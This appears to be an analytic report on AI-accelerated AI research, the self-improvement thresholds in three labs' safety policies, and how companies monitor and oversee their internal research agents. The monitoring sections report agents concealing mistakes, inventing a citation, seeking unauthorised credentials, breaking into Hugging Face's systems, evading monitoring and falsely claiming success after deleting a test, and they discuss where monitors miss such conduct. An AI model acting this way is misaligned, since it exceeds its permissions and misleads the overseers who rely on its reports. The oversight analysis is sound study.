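Burtsev set the 24 years from expert surveys and chose the other values to produce contrasting cases, so these are not forecasts. The row with a gain of 3 is the most instructive because R barely exceeds 1 and drops below it again before the halfway point, yet the second stretch takes 12 years instead of 72. A new approach to AI could raise the limit and start another episode of amplification.

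Companies also learn from one another. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.6 from their own work and each gains another 0.5 from the other's advances, together they have an R of 1.1, although neither would be self-amplifying alone. A scale that grades companies separately would miss this.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues reach nearly the same condition from growth economics. They break the feedback into three effects:

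- The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train an equally capable model.
- The research response is how much a more capable model adds to research effort.
- The capability response is how much more capable models become when algorithms get more efficient.

If the product of these is more than 1, progress keeps accelerating without more people or computing power. When capability is measured by algorithmic efficiency and there is no delay, this product equals Burtsev's R.

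Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1. Comparing models' scores with their training compute suggests that a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research response therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point, which is the threshold mentioned earlier.

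Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the research response. They estimate it at 9% per point by comparing two models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any uplift. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported a fourfold uplift. Growth of 9% per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points, and makes R about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and even an accurate figure would overstate the gain to research as a whole.

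Reasonable changes to the calibration can reverse the answer. The 9% is an average, and if the whole uplift came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold, which would roughly double the return to research and raise R to about 1.2. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

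In a note for METR, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) draws on the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies an R of 0.1 to 0.2. So the published estimates mostly put R below 1, but they differ severalfold.

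### If AI did all the research

The research response should rise as AI takes over more of the work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) agree that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold, but think it is probably getting close. They include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

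If AI research were fully automated, doubling the efficiency of the software could allow twice as many automated researchers to run on the same chips. Whether progress accelerates would then depend only on the return to research labour, r. Existing central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

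The estimates of r only weakly support such a dramatic result. In two of the three areas, the 90% range extends below 1. The data also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, so an r of 1.9 would fall to 0.95, which is below 1.

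Estimates of r could also be too low, because most ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as reinforcement learning and better tools. Most also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of researchers, although a few brilliant researchers may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could.

### The case for fizzling out

In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert calls the likely outcome "lossy self-improvement". He expects AI to become central to its own development while progress stays closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving a single score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Lambert also remembers that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design, caused excitement but never changed the job of a researcher. One person can direct three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful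 tasks a day.

R already includes losses, so their existence alone does not determine whether research becomes self-amplifying. Suppose a 1% rise in capability could speed up research by 1% but also makes it 0.5% harder. A company could then waste almost half the potential gain and still have an R above 1. Self-amplification therefore does not require Lambert's condition that the loop run without losing efficiency. The argument about agents is more serious because it implies that losses grow as the automated workforce does.

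In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds some experimental support for this. Running more agents often solves a problem faster, but the gains shrink quickly on harder problems. By contrast, the 17-month calculation uses estimates in which doubling the research workforce more than doubles its discoveries. If doubling the workforce only doubled discoveries and r stayed the same, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months. Enough duplication of work would reduce r below 1 and prevent the acceleration.

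The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where persistence and broad skill have let AI find many results that people had overlooked. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 they were solving famous open problems. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that research is beyond AI, but a weaker answer to concerns about diminishing returns, because overlooked results can run out.

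Computing power for experiments is another possible limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches opposite conclusions with two models. In the baseline model, extra research labour can largely make up for a shortage of computing power. In the other, experiments must grow with the largest training runs to be useful, so extra labour achieves little without more chips. Which model is right depends on how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small experiments. METR's finding that computing power is unlikely to hold Anthropic back for a year does not settle the question, because Anthropic's supply is still growing.

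Better AI can also earn money to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* shows that this economic feedback can combine with technical feedback to produce explosive growth. The economic feedback would be slower, though, since new data centres take years to build.

Training data may also run short. Today's models learn a technique from thousands of human-written tutorials and code samples, which won't exist for techniques that AI has just invented. Forethought accepts that this would slow progress, but argues that it would slow every step by about the same proportion. If steps that would have taken 10, 8 and 6.4 months each took 50% longer, they would take 15, 12 and 9.6 months, and progress would still accelerate. This argument holds if the proportion stays constant, but nobody has measured whether it does. A slowdown that grew with each step could cancel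 the acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a further possibility, a "growth spurt" that ends because AI can improve only part of the process. As in Amdahl's law, the part that AI cannot improve limits the total gain. R could be above 1 at the start and fall towards zero as the improvable part needed fewer and fewer resources. An early estimate above 1 would therefore need to be repeated.

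### What an outsider would need to see

A company that can save and rerun its automated research systems could estimate R with two comparisons. Suppose last year's system can improve last year's model by 10% in a month. With the same budget, it improves this year's model by only 8%, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. This year's system improves this year's model by 9%. The better system makes up for about half of the loss caused by rising difficulty, so R is about 0.5. R would be above 1 only if this year's system improved this year's model by more than 10%.

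For a whole company, outsiders would have to estimate the parts of R separately. The table combines the measurements Burtsev recommends with the data Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to release, and adds some practical ways to collect them.

| Quantity | What a company could publish | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive gain | Progress by teams randomly given a newer or an older model | Staff surveys and counts of code |
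| Operational closure | The share of AI-produced advances that reached the next model | Almost nothing |
| Rising difficulty | Training compute for each model since 2024, and research spending on staff, experiments and agents | Estimates of algorithmic progress from 3 to 10 times a year |
| Delay | When each model finished training, reached staff and first contributed to a successor | Mostly public release dates |
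| Transfer between companies | Which outside advances went into each model | Published papers and open models |

Data on spending on agents would be especially useful, because Cunningham and colleagues could find none that was public. They also suggest an easy way to look for bottlenecks, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, automated researchers alone will not speed up research much. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this kind of information.

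A chip shortage or hiring freeze could also provide a rough test without an experiment. When a company's staff and computing power stay flat for several development cycles, its progress should slow if R is below 1 and keep speeding up if R is above 1.

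## Levels that trigger safety duties at AI companies

AI companies have to decide how carefully to treat their own research before they have a reliable estimate of R. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a safety policy with capability thresholds for AI research, which are levels of ability or acceleration that call for extra safeguards or a report. The policies are voluntary, and each company decides whether it has crossed a threshold. But unlike most of the scales described so far, these levels have consequences, and one requires the company to halt development.

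### The three policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security controls in place.

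OpenAI's Critical level means fully automated AI research. A model can reach it by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent" (the leading indicator). It can also reach it by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months (the lagging indicator). At this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

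OpenAI's published figures on its agents could be used to argue either that it has reached the High level or that it hasn't. Unaided, the agents still fail at most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and a strong mid-career engineer would surely do better. But the agents work about three times as many hours as the staff, and three unreliable assistants may help as much as one reliable one. The research intern that OpenAI announced in September was a goal of its research programme, which is separate from the framework's levels.

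Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) also has two levels. Google reaches "acceleration level 1" when it has used a model to speed up AI development, and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A model reaches "automation level 1" when it can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels for acceleration and automation, based on a RAND scale for protecting a model's weights against theft and tampering. For acceleration it recommends level 3, which includes measures to stop anyone from accessing the weights on their own. For automation it recommends level 4, which adds isolation of the weights and better-protected data centres. Google DeepMind does not recommend level 4 for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from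 models built into a larger workflow, so a thief with only the weights would gain less.

Google DeepMind must also produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases such a model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. It can continue development without one. The framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it.

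Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has one threshold for AI research with two ways to meet it. Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets it if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations, in each case without significant help from AI.
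- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

The doubling applies to the rate of progress, not to researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which makes the effective scale of training nine times as large. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years' growth, a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

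If the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, test its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, but it does not commit to a pause. It would report on this work in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, with at least one outside expert reviewing them. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being just as risky, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision.

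| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level | High: as useful as a good engineering assistant for every researcher | Acceleration level 1: AI has substantially sped up AI progress | None |
| Upper level | Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or progress five times as fast for several months | Automation level 1: can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at similar cost | Can replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress is twice as fast, observed or expected |
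| Reference period | 2024 | "Historical rates", without dates | The fastest sustained progress without much help from AI |
| What follows | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt until safeguards are specified | Security level 3 or 4, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | Security projects, logging, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed internal body | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |

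### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

Anthropic's threshold has the best-documented history, partly because METR has reviewed the company's evidence twice. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had two levels for AI research, and the lower one was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but said that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, the company published a complete rewrite of the policy. The current version has no equivalent of the lower level, although Anthropic notes in it that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

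In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. A survey of how staff used the model was important to the argument, but METR thought it revealed little about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More seriously, the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

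METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but the report's readers had no good way of knowing that. The review also came late. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had by April.

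Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently because models had saturated its best task-based tests. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company also disclosed Model 2, an unreleased system more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

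For its November assessment, METR read both the public and the private versions of the August report, along with other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports. Anthropic's statement about the speed-up may still have been true. On METR's figures, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI sped it up by a factor of only about 1.6. Anthropic could therefore truthfully write that AI had not doubled its speed, even though its models were improving almost twice as fast as before. But a reader who took the statement as a measure of total acceleration would have underestimated it.

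Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It also acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again (UA.News, *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*). After METR published its assessment on 5 November, Cotra, who works at METR, compared it with the wording of Anthropic's policy. In Cotra's reading, quoted by Mowshowitz, the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

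On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus again to say it had determined that the company had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

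Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first covers only Mythos 5.2 and the second covers the progress Anthropic expects from later models. Anthropic made the second statement in a prospectus, and investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of one. This gave Anthropic a stronger reason to disclose the change than its voluntary policy did.

### Counting progress that has not happened yet

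A company can observe a doubling in its pace of progress only after it has happened, and it needs scores from several models to tell a doubling from noise. Suppose a company's progress starts at a baseline pace and speeds up each month by a tenth of that baseline, so that the pace doubles after ten months. If the company measures its average pace over the past year, it will not see a doubling until month 16, when the true pace is already 2.6 times the baseline. If it instead counts the pace it expects six months ahead, it will meet the threshold in month 4, when the true pace is 1.4 times the baseline. In the year between those two dates, its models make as much progress as they would in two years at the baseline pace.

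Safeguards take time to build, which is a strong argument for counting expected progress. Anthropic warned investors that AI could speed up model development beyond the company's ability to develop, test and introduce suitable safety measures. If a threshold counted only observed progress, the company would start work on those measures when it was already falling behind.

This problem is severe for OpenAI's lagging indicator. OpenAI would have to halt development only after three months at five times the 2024 pace, which amounts to 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Its leading indicator could trigger a halt sooner, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the framework does not explain what would make a research scientist "superhuman". The word needs a definition because models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks.

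Counting expectations also meant that Anthropic did not have to decide whether the observed figure had reached two. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below two, and its margin of error extends well to either side, so a test based only on observation would have depended on a difference too small to measure.

However, outsiders cannot check an expectation when a company announces it. Anthropic's wording also sets no time limit. Under a literal reading, a company that is confident AI will double the pace of progress within ten years has already met the threshold, and Anthropic might have met it years ago. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could also keep pushing back the date when it expects the doubling.

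A dated forecast would solve much of this. The company could state how fast it expects progress to be by a given date, and with what probability, and anyone could compare the forecast with what happened. Anthropic already makes such forecasts, since METR had access to predictions of a future model's scores. If the details are too sensitive to publish, the company could give them to an outside reviewer in advance.

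### Multipliers and baselines

A company can meet the threshold in one of the three policies but not in another. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, the company has probably passed Google DeepMind's threshold, which requires only a "substantial" acceleration. It would be right at its own threshold and at less than half the fivefold pace in OpenAI's. If the speedup is only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, it would be unclear whether Anthropic has passed even Google DeepMind's threshold, because that framework doesn't quantify "substantially".

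A threshold stated as a multiple is of little use unless it is clear what is being multiplied. The February version of Anthropic's policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers noticed that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. The difference is large because, by Greenblatt's formula, doubling researchers' speed alone makes models improve only about 1.3 times as fast.

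The choice of baseline could also determine whether Anthropic has met its threshold on observed progress. Under the policy, the baseline should be a period without significant help from AI. METR used March 2024 to October 2025, but by late 2025 AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code. If AI had already made progress 10% faster during that period, the acceleration would be about 2.1 times instead of 1.9. But the policy also bases the comparison on the fastest sustained progress, and METR thinks Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If the right baseline were 20% faster than METR's, the acceleration would be only about 1.6 times.

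Baselines also get harder to use with time. OpenAI's High level compares researchers with what the same people could do in 2024, but many will have forgotten how they worked then, and those who joined later have no such baseline. OpenAI can't easily recreate the old conditions either, since METR had trouble finding developers who would work without AI. OpenAI could have avoided some of these problems by timing its researchers on a set of tasks in 2024 and keeping the results.

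Google DeepMind's baseline, "historical rates", has no dates, so it could come to include recent years. If the company's progress doubled in speed and stayed at that pace, the faster pace would become part of the baseline after a few years, and the company would no longer appear to be accelerating. Anthropic's baseline avoids this by excluding progress that depended on AI, but Anthropic must then compare each new model with an ever more distant period, or with a guess about how fast the company would be moving without AI.

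### When tests can no longer rule a level out

Companies have often used difficult tasks to show that a model is below a threshold. If a model fails at things every researcher has to do, it cannot replace a researcher. But a model can pass all the tests and still be unable to do the job, so once it passes, the company can neither rule out that it has reached the level nor conclude that it has.

As the tests became less informative during 2026, Anthropic relied more on surveys and its own judgement. METR found that the February survey was weak evidence, and by August Anthropic was less confident in its rating.

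Anthropic had partly prepared for this. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not it could show that the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI took a similar approach in cybersecurity. After testing a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and consulting experts, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. If it applied the same standard to self-improvement, a saturated test would be a reason for caution. A company that instead requires proof that a model has reached the level will tend to conclude, as its tests become saturated, that the model has not.

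Google DeepMind also allows itself to use its own progress at speeding up AI research as evidence. The company does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so what its researchers achieve with a model in their daily work is a reasonable guide to the most that anyone could achieve with it. In areas such as weapons, internal results can understate what a model can do, because outsiders may try much harder than the company's testers to get dangerous help from it. Evidence from research progress does not saturate as a test does, but it comes from private records and shows what a model can do only after staff have learned to use it well.

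### Companies judging themselves

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reports that outside organisations evaluated GPT-5.5's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and its tendency to deliberately underperform on tests, but none evaluated self-improvement. The essay argues that independent bodies should decide whether a company has crossed a threshold, because companies have a large commercial interest in continuing development. Another critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest changes to that framework but finds that its new governance section is thin and that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

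Anthropic must get an external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The responsible scaling officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that a report leaves out that much. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company can withhold information from it only for legal reasons. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly on the report's reasoning and redactions within 30 days. At least 200 employees also see the full report.

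These are good rules, but it is unclear whether they apply yet. Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for AI research. In November Anthropic met the threshold on expected progress but maintained that its newest released model had not. On a literal reading of the policy, the company has crossed the threshold but may have no model that makes an outside review compulsory. It may well hold one anyway, since its general plans for the threshold include an external review. The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, will show which reading Anthropic has adopted.

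Even a thorough review would leave the decision with the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions in METR's assessment, is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer. McCandlish therefore shares responsibility for the company's official view of its risks. This is normal for a voluntary policy, but it shows why an outside group should be able to examine the same evidence. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as promising a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to the policy.

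The consequences of crossing a threshold also affect how willing a company is to admit that it has done so. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge in favour of more flexible responses. This probably made the announcement on 10 November easier. OpenAI would have to halt development at its Critical level, at least for a time, so it has a stronger incentive to find that a model falls short of that level. A threshold with heavier consequences offers more protection if the company applies it honestly, but it also increases the need for outside checks.

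### Why the companies want room for judgement

Anthropic argues that AI is developing too fast for anyone to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model is dangerous or which protections will be enough. Its policy therefore calls for a strong argument that the risks are under control instead of a fixed list of tests. The company acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument. It thinks the best solution would probably be for third parties to govern all leading developers and judge whether their arguments are adequate.

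Anthropic argues against binding itself to a pause because, if one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic makes an exception if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay development as needed until it could make a strong case that the risks were contained. Such evidence would be hard to find, since OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

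Google DeepMind gives similar reasons. It says the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, and argues that the strict security it recommends for automated research would do little good unless the whole industry adopted it.

The old policies may have limited Anthropic's flexibility less than they seemed to. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal views on Anthropic's rewrite, points out that the company could always revise its commitments, and that earlier versions specifically allowed this if competitors did not make similar commitments.

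Events in 2026 partly support the companies. The tests that Anthropic relied on at the start of the year were of little use by August, and a policy tied to them would have needed rewriting. This is a reason to use judgement in interpreting the evidence, but it does not justify an undated baseline, a forecast with no time limit or a review that the company can avoid through its choice of words. A company could set the baseline date, the forecast period and the conditions for a review in advance and still decide for itself what the results mean.

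Anthropic may soon update its policy again to keep people in control of designing and building new frontier models. UA.News reports that the company does not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude do this work by itself, without people meaningfully overseeing or understanding the process.

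## Evidence that people remain in charge

Outsiders need measurements, not just a company's assurances, to judge whether people effectively oversee the AI systems that do its research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much AI research has been automated and whether oversight and safety work are keeping up.

They define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by checking AI-written code for errors. The quantity that matters most to them is the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves:

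oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved.

Automation could widen this gap, because agents produce more code and decisions per hour than people do, and a company with fewer researchers has fewer people who could spot a mistake. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor software continuously, which its staff would not accept for themselves.

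### Fourteen proposed metrics

| Metric | Who would collect it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | Companies and outside testers | Whether AI is improving faster at capability research than at safety research |
| 2. Scores of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Companies and outside researchers | Whether people who oversee AI still improve its work |
| 3. Trials in which an AI is told to sabotage research | Companies | How often the company's own oversight systems catch it |
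| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | Companies and outside testers | How much watching a model needs |
| 5. Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Companies and outside researchers | How fast AI is advancing, and safety work with it |
| 6. Staff surveys on productivity | Companies, with surveys designed by outsiders | Whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams |
| 7. Surveys on AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | How much AI shapes these decisions and how closely people check it |
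| 8. Records of how researchers spend their time | Companies, with tracking software built by outsiders | How many hours people spend reviewing AI's work |
| 9. Defects in AI-produced work | Companies | How many errors get past each kind of review |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | Whether the need for oversight is growing |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers, by team | Companies, or outsiders using public sources | Whether enough skilled people remain to do the overseeing |
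| 12. Computing power by type of work | Companies, or outsiders using public sources | How much goes to running agents inside the company |
| 13. Computing's share of research spending | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | Whether spending is moving from people to machines |
| 14. Lists of what AI may do without approval | Companies | Which important actions no person has to review |

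Metric 9 comes closest to measuring the oversight gap, but it takes the most effort because a company has to track which work AI produced, who reviewed it and when anyone found a fault. Chan and colleagues suggest metrics 7, 8 and 14 for companies that want a simpler start, but these are easier to misread. A permission list records the rules, but managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

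The metrics are more useful together. If AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common, that would be more worrying than either change alone. Most of the metrics lag behind events. Companies would also collect nearly all of them about themselves, so a company that feared government intervention could understate how much it had automated.

Companies have published rough equivalents of two of the metrics. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed code change before it is merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents and found that it would have caught about a third of those bugs. This figure resembles metric 9, but it covers only bugs that had already caused incidents, in code that Anthropic credits to its engineers. It doesn't show how many of Claude's own errors get past human reviewers.

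OpenAI has disclosed incidents of the kind that metric 10 would count. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI described six previously unreported cases from the preceding six months. Its models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, invented a citation and sought credentials they were not authorised to have. This small count depends on how many incidents OpenAI noticed and which ones it thought worth reporting.

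### Anthropic's monitoring figures

Anthropic has published the fullest set of oversight figures, for the summer of 2026. Its online monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, and can block it. Its offline monitor reads the records afterwards and looks for problems that develop more slowly or involve several agents. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists Anthropic's three measures of this monitoring: coverage, latency (how quickly the check happens) and the rate at which cases are escalated, none of which shows what share of bad actions the monitors catch.

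According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 45 per agent per hour. That is too many for people to check each one, so human oversight depends on how well the automated monitors select what people review. The figure of 30,000 does not include any agents running elsewhere in the company, and it does not measure what the agents were allowed to do.

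All of these agents' actions went through the online monitor. This is an improvement on the practices publicly known in the spring. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI, who found that Anthropic and OpenAI both reviewed their coding agents only after a session had ended. A warning could therefore arrive after staff had merged the code.

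A company that monitors every agent on one platform may still have unmonitored agents elsewhere, and its coverage figure will leave them out if its list of places where agents run is incomplete. Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among the report's topics.

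The online monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 in August. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most bad behaviour. If every block was correct, a monitor that catches 90% of bad decisions would have missed about 2,300 that month, and one that catches 10% would have missed about 190,000. The published block rate would be the same in both cases, and also if most of the blocks were false alarms.

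Data from outside Anthropic don't resolve this. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset and from the research group Transluce's own use. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. These rates can't be compared directly with the figure of one in 47,000, because they count sessions and that figure counts decisions. If each session had 1,000 decisions and each bad session had one bad decision, 2% of sessions would be one decision in 50,000. Zhang also counted some behavior that involves no action a monitor would obviously block, such as an agent saying it had converted all the tests when it had deleted one.

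The offline monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every 1,000. A further automated review ranks them, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. These figures imply that the monitor processes 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people see about one in every one to two million.

Those 50 cases could be all the serious ones, or only as many as the staff have time to read. Help Net Security reported in June that people at Anthropic read roughly 30 summaries a week. If staff time limits the number of cases, that number will stay flat even if agents start to behave worse. Anthropic could find out which is true by having people read a random sample of the flagged transcripts that the system did not escalate. If they read 1,000 and found ten serious cases, there would be about 1,000 such cases a week that no person had seen.

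The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also found problems with human review. An agent usually submits its code with its own explanation of what it did, and reviewers tend to accept both. Over months, agents' code and tests fill the codebase and become reviewers' standard for what is normal. Any blind spot the agents share can then end up in the tests meant to catch it.

### Computing power for safety work

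From 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, which includes alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The share was about 12% within research driven by AI. Business Today reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and calls computing power an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

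If AI-driven research is part of the total, the two percentages also imply that it used at most half of the research computing power, because 12% of any larger share would exceed 6% of the whole. This limit is loose, but most companies have disclosed less about the computing power behind AI-directed experiments.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes the 6% as going to "safety monitoring", which would be a much narrower activity than the figure covers. The figure is also from a single week, so it can't show a trend.

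Even a year of such figures would measure only what goes into safety research. If Anthropic tripled its research computing power and kept the share at 6%, safety work would get three times as much, but so would everything else. Safety would keep pace only if it gained as much from the extra computing power as capability research did. Chan and colleagues argue that it might not, because safety is harder to measure, particularly if models hide their misbehaviour, and so may be harder for AI to speed up. They therefore want companies to compare AI's progress on safety tasks with its progress on capability tasks.

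OpenAI reports that the human workweeks it recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas. Growth picked up after a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI did not publish the totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety now has a larger share of its research effort.

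### Testing whether the monitors work

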